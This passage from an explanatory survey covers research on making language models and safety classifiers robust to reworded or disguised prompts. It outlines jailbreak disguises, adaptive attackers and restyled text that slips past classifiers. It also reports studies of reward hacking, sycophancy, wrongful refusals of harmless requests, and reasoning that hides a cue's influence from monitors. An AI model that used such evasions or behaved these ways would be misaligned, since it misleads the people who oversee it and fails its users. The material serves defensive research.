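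They then added about 5,000 harmless political requests that were close counterparts of harmful ones, and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The model wrongly refused 3% to 8% of the harmless test requests in runs with the added examples, and up to 49% in runs without them. In the cleanest comparison, at the same point in training, the rate was 4.2% with the examples and 32.9% without them.

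Refusals of the harmful half fell too, from 91.9% to 87.7%, so the share of harmful requests that got through rose by half, from 8.1% to 12.3%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. If 10 of 1,000 requests near the boundary were harmful, the pairs would prevent about 285 wrongful refusals and let through less than one additional harmful request. If 500 were harmful, the pairs would prevent about 144 wrongful refusals and let through 21 more harmful requests.

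The source of the helpful answers also mattered. Replacing another model's answers with Qwen's own verified answers cut wrongful refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe replies. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that the two sets of prompts were almost the same but not identical, so they can't attribute the whole difference to the answers.

These experiments covered one topic and mostly one model. The test pairs came from a separate collection of political requests, but the same program generated both the test pairs and the training pairs. The tests therefore use new requests near a familiar boundary. The model might draw that boundary less accurately if someone rewrote both halves of each pair as poems.

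## Experiments that train for the same behaviour across versions of a prompt

When developers add altered requests to the refusal data, they need a good reply for each one. In consistency training, that reply comes from the model itself. The developer takes a plain harmful request that the model already refuses, alters it (for example, by setting it inside a story), and trains the model to respond to the altered version as it does to the plain one.

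If $x$ is a prompt and $g$ is an alteration, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,g}\big[d\big(f_\theta(gx),\, f_\theta(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is whatever should stay the same, such as the model's reply or its internal state, and $d$ measures the difference. Ordinary augmentation uses a label from a person in place of $f_\theta(x)$. Consistency training needs no label, but it is only as good as the model's behaviour on the plain prompt.

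*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to earlier work on consistency regularization. In 2020, Xie and colleagues used unlabelled data to train image and text classifiers to make the same prediction for an example and an augmented copy of it. Other researchers trained image networks to produce similar internal activations for differently augmented versions of the same picture. Chua and colleagues later applied the idea to language models to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong.

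### Matching replies or matching activations

Irpan and colleagues compared two versions of the method. In output matching, which comes from Chua and colleagues, the model first replies to the plain prompt $x$. Fine-tuning then makes that reply, $y$, more likely when the model sees the altered prompt $\tilde{x}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}),$$

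where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Activation matching ignores the reply and compares what happens inside the model as it reads the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The list of numbers $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the model's internal state at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ is the model's settings before the training. Comparing every token made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues compared only the ending that both prompts share. They had first checked the idea by copying activations from one prompt to the other. With this copying, the small model Gemma 2 2B resisted a wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

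The jailbreak experiments used harmful requests altered in several ways, keeping only the cases where the model refused the plain version and answered the altered one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The test included familiar and new jailbreaks, along with harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model | Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
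|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 71.3% | 44.4% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| | Activation matching | 13.5% | 24.6% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| | Output matching | 3.5% | 17.4% | 72.1% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | Activation matching | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| | Output matching | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
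| | Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| | Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Output matching was the stronger defence on every model, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse about 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from 2%. These prompts are designed to resemble jailbreaks, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be much lower. The two sets of harmless test prompts are small (86 and 105 prompts), so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

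The extra refusals probably occurred because every training example ended in a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would help, as it did in the experiments on wider refusal data, but they added none because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. They report that some milder training settings gave smaller safety gains and fewer wrongful refusals.

Activation matching caused few extra refusals, but more than half of the ClearHarm attacks still worked on the two newer models in the table. Using both methods together on Gemini gave about the same results as output matching alone. The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with output matching, its replies to the two versions of a prompt became more alike, but its internal states moved further apart.

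They had also expected a model's own fresh replies to be better training data than replies from an older model. That was clearly true for sycophancy. Gemini's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on replies from GPT-3.5, but only to 89.1% after training on its own. For jailbreaks the evidence was mixed. After training on replies from the previous Gemini model, attacks on ClearHarm succeeded more often (11.2%), but the model answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

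### Other parts of the model and other attacks

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried matching two other internal quantities: the attention weights and the activations inside the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They also studied more than sycophancy and ordinary jailbreaks, and some of their tests show how far the training carries over.

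In one test, innocent biographical facts led the model to take on the identities of historical or fictional figures, including some very harmful ones. The researchers trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 examples about a single figure and tested it on that figure and 43 others. Output matching stopped the model from adopting any of these identities and did not change its behaviour with harmless figures. Matching the feed-forward activations also stopped this, but it worsened the model's behaviour with harmless figures.

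There was also some transfer between kinds of failure. Output matching trained only on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy, and feed-forward matching trained only on sycophancy reduced jailbreaks. This is encouraging because the alterations in the two cases look very different.

In another test, a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers until its replies began to resemble distress. Output matching nearly eliminated these replies, but all three kinds of internal matching made them more common than with no training. So a method that works on one kind of alteration isn't necessarily safe to use on another.

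### Correcting the model's own replies

Output matching trains the model to copy a finished refusal, so the model never gets feedback on what it would have written itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that this leads the model to memorise the surface forms of the training prompts. In their alternative, the model being trained writes a reply to the altered prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the plain prompt, scores that reply token by token. "On-policy" means that the replies come from the current version of the model, so they change as training proceeds.

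The score for token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy. The training lowers the average of these scores.

Suppose that, in an invented example, the first word can only be "Sure" or "Sorry". On the altered prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. On the plain prompt, the frozen copy gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The score for "Sure" is $\log(0.6/0.01) = 4.1$, and the score for "Sorry" is $\log(0.4/0.99) = -0.9$. The average, weighted by how often the model picks each word, is

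$$0.6 \times 4.1 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = 2.1.$$

It reaches its minimum of zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so training makes "Sure" less likely and "Sorry" more likely.

Han and colleagues ran the jailbreak experiment on two Qwen3 models and on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. They trained on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a version that hid it in a role-play or scenario, and tested on 100 other requests with the same kind of disguise. Before training, the fixed set of attacks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. Afterwards the rate was at most 1% with on-policy training and at most 4% with output matching, so the two methods differed little on this test.

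An adaptive attacker did reveal a difference between output matching and on-policy training. The researchers trained an attacker model against each defended model in turn, using a few of the test requests, then tested it on the rest. A request counted as a success if any of up to 40 attempts worked. The attacker succeeded on 97% of requests against the undefended models, about 5% with output matching and almost none with on-policy training. With output matching, the rates were roughly 12% for the smaller Qwen3 model and 4% for the larger one, compared with 0% and 1% with on-policy training. A table in the appendix gives higher rates for output matching, 16.9% and 12.0%, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but both sets of figures favour on-policy training.

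This is a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks, and both methods did well on it. But it covers only part of what an attacker could do. The training prompts, the test prompts and the examples that guided the attacker all used role-play and scenarios, so the held-out requests were new but were transformed in a familiar way. An attack success rate of zero on 83 requests is also compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

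The training also affected the models' general abilities. The table shows some of the larger changes after jailbreak training.

| Model and test | Before | Output matching | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, following instructions | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

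Output matching stopped every adaptive attack on gpt-oss-20b but left the model barely able to do mathematics. The model may be safe largely because it is no longer much use for anything. On-policy training avoided this collapse, though Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on two tests, which is hard to call minimal. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to output matching, because Han and colleagues trained it with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times higher in the jailbreak experiment, which could have caused some of the damage.

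On-policy training did better than output matching on sycophancy as well. On average, the three models tested picked the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after output matching and 8.1% after on-policy training. The main disadvantage of on-policy training is that it is slower, because the model has to write new replies throughout. The three on-policy jailbreak runs took about 16 hours in total, compared with about 20 minutes for output matching.

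Two papers from October 2026 extend this self-teaching approach. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) applies it to prompts that an attack has altered to break the model's safety. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) uses it against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model has to process, such as a picture. The frozen copy receives the picture with those instructions erased.

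### Which version should change

All these methods use the model's behaviour on the plain prompt as the target for the other versions. If a trainer only penalises differences in behaviour between versions, the model can reduce the penalty by getting worse on the version it handles well. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in reinforcement learning, where the model tries out replies and a program rewards the good ones.

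Some prompts have answers that a program can check by rule, such as multiple-choice questions about whether a request is acceptable. Open-ended replies need a judge model, which makes mistakes that the trained model can learn to exploit. Let $R_a$ be the failure rate on the checkable version, called the anchor, and $R_o$ the failure rate on the open-ended version. A symmetric penalty gives the objective

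$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a - R_o)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $R_a$ is 0.1 and $R_o$ is 0.5. A small increase $\epsilon$ in $R_a$ adds $0.5\epsilon$ to the first term and takes $0.2\lambda\epsilon$ off the second. If $\lambda$ is above 2.5, the objective improves when the model gets worse at the checkable questions.

The remedy is to treat the anchor's failure rate as a fixed number when computing the penalty:

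$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \lambda\,(R_o - \bar{R}_a)^2.$$

The bar means that the penalty changes only the open-ended behaviour and does not affect $R_a$. The penalty also applies when the open-ended replies seem to do better than the anchor, on the assumption that the model has probably found a way to fool the judge.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral and mathematical questions, each in several versions. The table shows results on safety prompts generated with a different model and procedure from the training prompts. In the last column, a request counts as a success only if the model handled every version correctly.

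| Model or training | Single prompts correct | All versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 85.1% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| With symmetric penalty | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| With anchored penalty | 88.2% | 60.8% |

The symmetric penalty made the model both less consistent and less accurate, as the argument predicts. The anchored penalty raised the strict score more than fourfold, but the model still got at least one version wrong for nearly four in ten requests. The strict score is closer to what matters for security, because an attacker needs only one version to work. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less informative, because the smaller model had trained on these kinds of questions and answer formats, and GPT-5.2 presumably had not.

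A further test replaced the judge with a crude rule that rewarded any open-ended reply containing typical words of refusal. The model given ordinary training learned to satisfy the rule without becoming safer, whereas the anchored model still improved according to a proper judge. The main experiments didn't measure wrongful refusals separately or include an adaptive attacker, so they don't show how much the method would inconvenience ordinary users or how well it would withstand determined attacks.

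### Copied faults

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the plain prompt. If a model answers 10% of plain harmful requests and 50% of the same requests written as news stories, perfect consistency would lower the second figure only to 10%. The training would also copy wrongful refusals. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided this by removing examples where the model had misbehaved on the plain prompt. Someone has to recognise misbehaviour to remove those examples, so the method still needs some labels.

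In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open-weight models one of four faults and then applied several kinds of consistency training. The first fault was reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only passes the tests. The second was emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave that can follow training on narrow bad examples such as risky financial advice. The others were sycophancy and reliance on misleading patterns in the data. The table gives the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points.

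| Fault | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading patterns | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy got worse, which seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues. But their models usually gave honest answers to plain questions, so there was good behaviour to copy. The models that Africa and Mani used were already systematically sycophantic, and their replies to the plain prompts often contained the fault. (The increase for output matching was within the range of chance, while the one for activation matching was not.)

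Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. The reward-hacking replies varied widely between models, while the sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because in related experiments, training a model on its own replies with no attempt to make them consistent also reduced reward hacking somewhat.

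These faults were artificial, and the risk may be smaller for finished chat models. When models were trained on their own selected replies, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models, which have had no chat training, but hardly changed in the chat versions. More worrying, consistency training raised the average score on a test of harmful compliance from 0.003 to 0.113, on a scale of 0 to 1, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. None of this training aimed to change refusals. Consistency may not be the cause, because the experiments on style showed that fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken refusals by itself, but a developer would need to test for the effect either way.

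A related problem is that the two versions sometimes should *not* get the same reply, as when the alteration adds a stated intention to do harm. Training the model to ignore that addition would teach it something false, as labelling an upside-down 6 as a 6 does in image augmentation. Irpan and colleagues raise a similar worry, that a model might learn to ignore too much of its prompt. They found only limited signs of this, but their tests were not exhaustive.

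### Hidden influence and rate matching

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it for problems. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that output matching can make such monitoring less useful. The reply to a plain question never mentions the user's opinion, because the question doesn't contain one. A model trained to copy that reply when the user does give an opinion learns not to mention the opinion, though it may still be influenced by it.

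To measure this, they took only the questions where adding a misleading cue had switched the model's answer to the wrong option the cue favoured, and counted how often the reply mentioned the cue. Output matching made these mentions substantially less frequent in both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, for the kind of cue used in training and on average for five other kinds. A control model trained only on plain questions showed no such drop, so the consistency training caused it, rather than fine-tuning in general.

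Their alternative, rate matching, constrains only the behaviour that the developer cares about. The program samples many replies to each version of a question, and a classifier marks each reply $T = 1$ if it gives the answer favoured by the cue and $T = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of replies marked 1 for the altered question and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share for the plain one. Each reply to the altered question earns the reward

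$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p).$$

Suppose the model picks the favoured answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. A reply that picks it gets a reward of $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and a reply that doesn't gets $+0.14$. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the model pick the favoured answer less often until the two rates are equal, when every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a reply isn't penalised for discussing the cue.

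Output matching reduced wrong switches more than rate matching did on the kind of cue used in training. On the other five kinds, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching gave an average improvement with gpt-oss-20b. Rate matching also largely preserved how often the models mentioned the cue, except that mentions fell significantly for gpt-oss-20b on the trained kind. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for output matching, but it sampled 128 replies to each version of each question and used much more computing power overall.

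Rewarding only the final answer makes hidden influence less likely but doesn't rule it out. Imran and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on outputs alone can make the written reasoning look safer than it is. They also counted indirect references to the cue as mentions, and a monitor that isn't told what to look for might miss some of these.

Rate matching doesn't remove the problem of copied faults, because the target is still a rate that the model itself produces. But a developer with several versions of a request could choose the lowest rate among them as the target, instead of the rate on the plain version, so no plain version is needed. That could be useful for jailbreaks, where the harmful purpose is often spread through the whole prompt and nobody can cleanly remove the disguise. The classifier would then mark whether a reply gave harmful help, and the model could refuse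 in any words, including words that name the disguise. So far, Imran and colleagues have tested the method only on sycophancy in multiple-choice questions.

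## Safety classifiers under paraphrase, unusual inputs and public testing

A safety classifier is easier to study than a chat model because it gives one score for a whole prompt or reply. A developer can measure how much rewording changes the score, and can train the classifier to keep it steady. Most published experiments use small classifiers that anyone can download. Anthropic has published detailed results on the classifiers it uses commercially to guard its Claude models.

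### Confidence in the early classifiers

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine classifiers from 2023 and 2024 on 12 benchmarks. These classifiers are language models that answer in words, so the researchers converted their raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into probabilities.

Most of the classifiers were overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. The original Llama Guard's error was 28.5% on prompts and 22.7% on replies.

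Jailbreaks made the classifiers' confidence scores much less reliable. On prompts altered by known attacks, the six classifiers that can judge prompts had calibration errors between 35% and 69%. On the replies to those prompts, all nine classifiers had errors between 12% and 31%. The errors may be lower on replies because an attack changes the prompt more than the reply. WildGuard still recognised most of the altered prompts as harmful, with an F1 score of 92.8% (a measure that combines the share of harmful prompts detected with the share of alarms that are correct). Yet its calibration error on them was 34.9%, so a classifier can detect attacks well even when its confidence scores are unreliable.

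Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the classifiers' confidence scores without retraining the classifiers. Temperature scaling lowered the average error on replies for eight of the nine classifiers, but by at most 3.3 percentage points. On jailbreak prompts, it changed the error by less than four points for every classifier.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It measures how the classifier scores a blank input and divides that bias out:

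$$\hat p(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{blank})}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives a blank input a 0.9 probability of being safe and gives a prompt 0.8. Contextual calibration divides the prompt's probabilities by the blank input's, which gives 0.89 for "safe" and 2 for "unsafe", or 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling to sum to 1. The prompt is now classified as unsafe, so contextual calibration can move the decision boundary, which temperature scaling cannot do.

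It lowered the average error on ordinary prompts by less than three points for five of the six classifiers, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. The effects on jailbreak prompts were larger but inconsistent. Llama Guard 2's error fell from 59.6% to 35.0%, while one Aegis classifier's rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

Some classifiers that are supposed to assess a reply rely heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify blank replies, which are harmless whatever the prompt was. The average probability it assigned to "safe" was 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones.

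### Paraphrases that change the verdict

A verdict can also depend on the wording of the reply. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that scored two polite refusals very differently. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received a safety score of 0.98, where 1 is safest, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" received only 0.41. The word "unsafe" alone may have lowered the score. When Liu and colleagues gave the original Llama Guard only that word as a prompt, its probability of "safe" was 18%, compared with 76% for a blank prompt.

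To measure the problem, Pinneri and Louizos collected replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and had a small language model paraphrase them. They then ran six classifiers on the originals and the paraphrases. A reply counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets the opposite verdict. The table groups the replies by the classifier's score for the original, where 0.25 or less is confidently unsafe and 0.75 or more is confidently safe.

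| Classifier | Confidently unsafe, flipped | In between, flipped | Confidently safe, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

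Flips among replies scored between the two extremes are unsurprising, because a small change in score can cross the boundary at 0.5. Flips among confidently unsafe replies are more serious, because the classifier gave the original a high score for harm but labelled at least one paraphrase safe. The percentages suggest that this second group was small, since 35.7% is 5 out of 14 and 53.1% is 17 out of 32, so the differences between classifiers may be due to chance.

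Some of the flips may also be correct. The model that wrote the paraphrases also checked whether they kept the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Keeping only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but missed over 90% of the pairs that were close in meaning. In one of the published examples, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence allows authorised people in, so a different score is arguably correct.

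### Training on sets of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos used the paraphrases to train the classifiers, without any new labels. Like the consistency training of chat models, their method asks for the same behaviour on every version of a text. For a set of $n$ paraphrases with scores $p_i$, the training computes one target score $\hat p$ and reduces the average distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|.$$

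Training towards the average score, the obvious target, worked badly. Suppose, in an invented example, that five paraphrases of a harmful reply score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. Most of the verdicts are "unsafe", but the average is 0.51, so training would push all five scores just over the boundary into "safe". In the experiments, training on the average gave few flips, but a classifier that calls everything safe would have none, and accuracy fell because scores drifted upwards. For some classifiers, no reply remained in the confidently unsafe group.

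Their alternative looks at how the scores are spread. It first converts each score to log-odds, $z = \log(p/(1-p))$, and then computes a measure of lopsidedness from the quartiles:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}.$$

The target is near the 25th percentile if a few scores are much higher than the rest (positive skew), near the 40th if the scores are balanced, and near the 75th if a few are much lower. In the invented example, the skew is 0.75, so the target is 0.20 and all five verdicts become "unsafe".

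This training can spread a classifier's errors, as it can in chat models. If the classifier recognises the harm in only one paraphrase out of five, the target will normally be a "safe" score, and training will change the one correct verdict to "safe".

Overall accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human labels, rose for five of the six classifiers. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points. Both ShieldGemma models were still right only 49% of the time, so for them consistency isn't worth much. (ShieldGemma checks a text against one policy at a time, which may make it a poor fit for a general benchmark.)

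Pinneri and Louizos also report that flips fell by about 58%. This figure is based on an average that gives three confidence groups equal weight, although they differ greatly in size. The average can fall when replies move between groups, even if no verdict changes. Temperature scaling moves replies in this way, and it lowered the average for the untrained classifiers from 36.1% to 21.1%.

A simpler split at 0.5 avoids that problem. With training, the share of unsafe originals that flipped fell for all six classifiers, from an average of 68% to 45%. The share of safe originals that flipped rose for five of the six, though it stayed below 4%. But training also changes which originals the classifier calls unsafe. For the small Llama Guard, the share of unsafe originals that flipped fell from 79.49% to 36.78%. The smallest counts that fit those percentages are 31 out of 39 and 32 out of 87.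 If those are the real counts, the number that flipped barely changed, and the rate fell because the classifier called more originals unsafe.

The effect on calibration was mixed. The table gives the calibration error on BeaverTails, with and without temperature scaling.

| Classifier | Original | Original, scaled | Trained | Trained, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 25.6% | 17.4% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
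| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 28.7% | 18.1% | 18.6% | 12.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 8.7% | 8.7% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 4.7% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 48.4% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 23.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 48.4% | 32.2% | 42.8% | 22.0% |

Pinneri and Louizos report an improvement of up to 40%, but the largest drop in calibration error in their results is about 35%, for the small Llama Guard. The error rose for both Granite Guardian models, which were already well calibrated. This resembles the mixup experiments, where training that lowered confidence helped overconfident image classifiers and harmed the others. Scaling after training gave the lowest error for five of the six classifiers, so training and scaling seem to complement each other.

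### Styles absent from the training

Pinneri and Louizos next rewrote the replies in four styles that the training hadn't included: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Each cell shows the share of replies whose classification changed with the rewrite, before and after training.

| Classifier | Confidently unsafe | In between | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.47% → 10.04% |
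| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.26% → 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.90% → 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.44% → 30.29% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.69% → 3.97% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.52% → 10.18% |

They conclude that the gains carry over to new styles. This holds for all six classifiers on confidently unsafe replies, though the same caution about small groups applies. In one example, a reply recommending that people with mental disabilities be kept apart from society scored 0.26 on Llama Guard, and 0.94 after it was rewritten in old-fashioned English. After training, the scores fell to 0.09 and 0.41, so the rewrite no longer passed as safe.

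Among confidently safe replies, however, flips rose for three of the six classifiers. Most replies in ordinary use are presumably confidently safe, so a small rise in this group can outweigh large improvements in the others. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 replies are confidently safe, 30 are in between and 20 are confidently unsafe. At the larger Llama Guard's flip rates, total flips would rise from about 98 to about 125, even though flips fell in the other two groups.

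Each of these extra flips is a false alarm if the original reply was harmless, but a correct detection if the reply was harmful and the classifier missed it until it was rewritten in pirate talk. The flip rates don't distinguish the two. False alarms seem more likely to explain most of the rise, because the training deliberately favours lower safety scores, but checking this would require human labels for the restyled replies.

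The experiment also doesn't include an attacker searching for a rewrite that works. Even so, after training, 17% to 37% of replies confidently rated unsafe had a restyled version that passed. Pinneri and Louizos present the method as a complement to training against attacks and leave combining the two to future work.

### Treating the alteration as a warning

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses altered examples for nearly the opposite purpose, training a detector to detect certain alterations rather than ignore them. The detector checks pairs of images and text before they reach a chat model. The idea is that a jailbreak leaves traces that ordinary inputs lack, so a developer can train the detector on imitations of those traces without collecting real attacks.

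The training starts from 239 harmless pairs, such as a photograph with a question about it, and alters them in three ways. Some alterations break the connection between image and text, for example by swapping in a question about a different picture. Others insert a phrase about a harmful topic or add role-play instructions. The detector learns to give the altered pairs higher scores than the originals. It also learns to treat pairs with mild changes, such as cropped images and paraphrased questions, like the originals, so the developer still has to decide which changes are harmless.

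Each kind of alteration has its own score, and the detector adds them up with learned weights:

$$E(x) = \alpha S_{\text{mismatch}} + \beta S_{\text{format}} + \gamma S_{\text{topic}}.$$

The detector flags the input if $E(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Jing and colleagues correctly say that the training uses no labelled harmful examples, but the detector uses a list of 13 harmful topics, and they chose the threshold with the help of real harmful samples.

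On three collections of image-and-text jailbreaks, the detector scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input about 98% of the time. The best earlier detector, JailDAM, reached 95% to 96%. Using only one of the new detector's three scores lowered its figure to between 78% and 92%. With all three, it reached 96% or more on five newer sets of attacks, but only 85% on inputs whose image and text are harmless separately but dangerous together.

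Some harmless inputs have the same traces as attacks, and the detector made more mistakes on these. The table shows the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flagged.

| Harmless inputs | SelfGuard | JailDAM |
|---|---|---|
| Long, complex or template-based questions | 20.2% | 34.9% |
| Questions that use safety-related words | 18.4% | 81.7% |
| Role-play | 6.9% | 34.0% |
| Image and text only loosely related | 3.7% | 30.3% |

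SelfGuard is clearly better than JailDAM on all four, but it flags one in five unusual questions, which would be far too many for a public service. It might still be useful as a first filter that sends suspicious inputs to a more careful check.

The tests against attackers are also limited. One used images whose pixels an algorithm had optimised to make a chat model misbehave. The detector recognised these well, but the algorithm had not been set up to evade it. Jing and colleagues leave for future work attacks that adjust the image and text together to evade the detector, and conversations in which the harm builds up over several turns. An attacker who knows what the detector looks for could try to make a request look more ordinary by using a matching picture and avoiding role-play.

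### Rewrites made for the task

How a developer generates the altered examples also matters. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, compared two methods for a small classifier with 180 million parameters. One was back-translation, which translates a text into another language and then back into English. In their own method, a language model finds the phrases that might be harmful, replaces them with others that keep the same intent, and lightly paraphrases the rest.

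The classifier was trained on only 200 or 2,000 labelled examples and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. In the simplest training method, the classifier predicts the label of a lightly altered text. If its confidence is high enough, that prediction becomes the label for a heavily altered copy. Overconfidence is a particular risk here because it lets wrong predictions into the training data.

The table shows F1 scores for the most elaborate training method, MultiMatch, which combines the predictions of three classifiers that share one network. "Labels only" means ordinary training without unlabelled texts or augmentation. The labelled examples came from WildGuard's data, so the other test sets show how well the training carries over to different data.

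| Test set | Labels only, 200 | Back-translation, 200 | Task-specific, 200 | Labels only, 2,000 | Back-translation, 2,000 | Task-specific, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, WildGuard | 0.748 | 0.780 | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.856 |
| Prompts, OpenAI | 0.531 | 0.547 | 0.589 | 0.659 | 0.630 | 0.585 |
| Prompts, Aegis 2.0 | 0.642 | 0.571 | 0.672 | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.776 |
| Replies, WildGuard | 0.586 | 0.611 | 0.607 | 0.689 | 0.709 | 0.704 |
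| Replies, XSTest | 0.560 | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.641 | 0.557 | 0.672 |
| Replies, Aegis 2.0 | 0.566 | 0.544 | 0.538 | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.683 |

Task-specific rewriting worked better than back-translation for prompts when labels were scarce. With 2,000 labels, its score was within 0.014 of that of a classifier trained on all 77,000 labelled prompts. With 200 labels, back-translation did slightly better on replies, perhaps because the small language models that wrote the task-specific versions struggled with longer texts. Dinută and colleagues found that back-translation often changed the text too little or, especially when it went through Russian, changed it completely.

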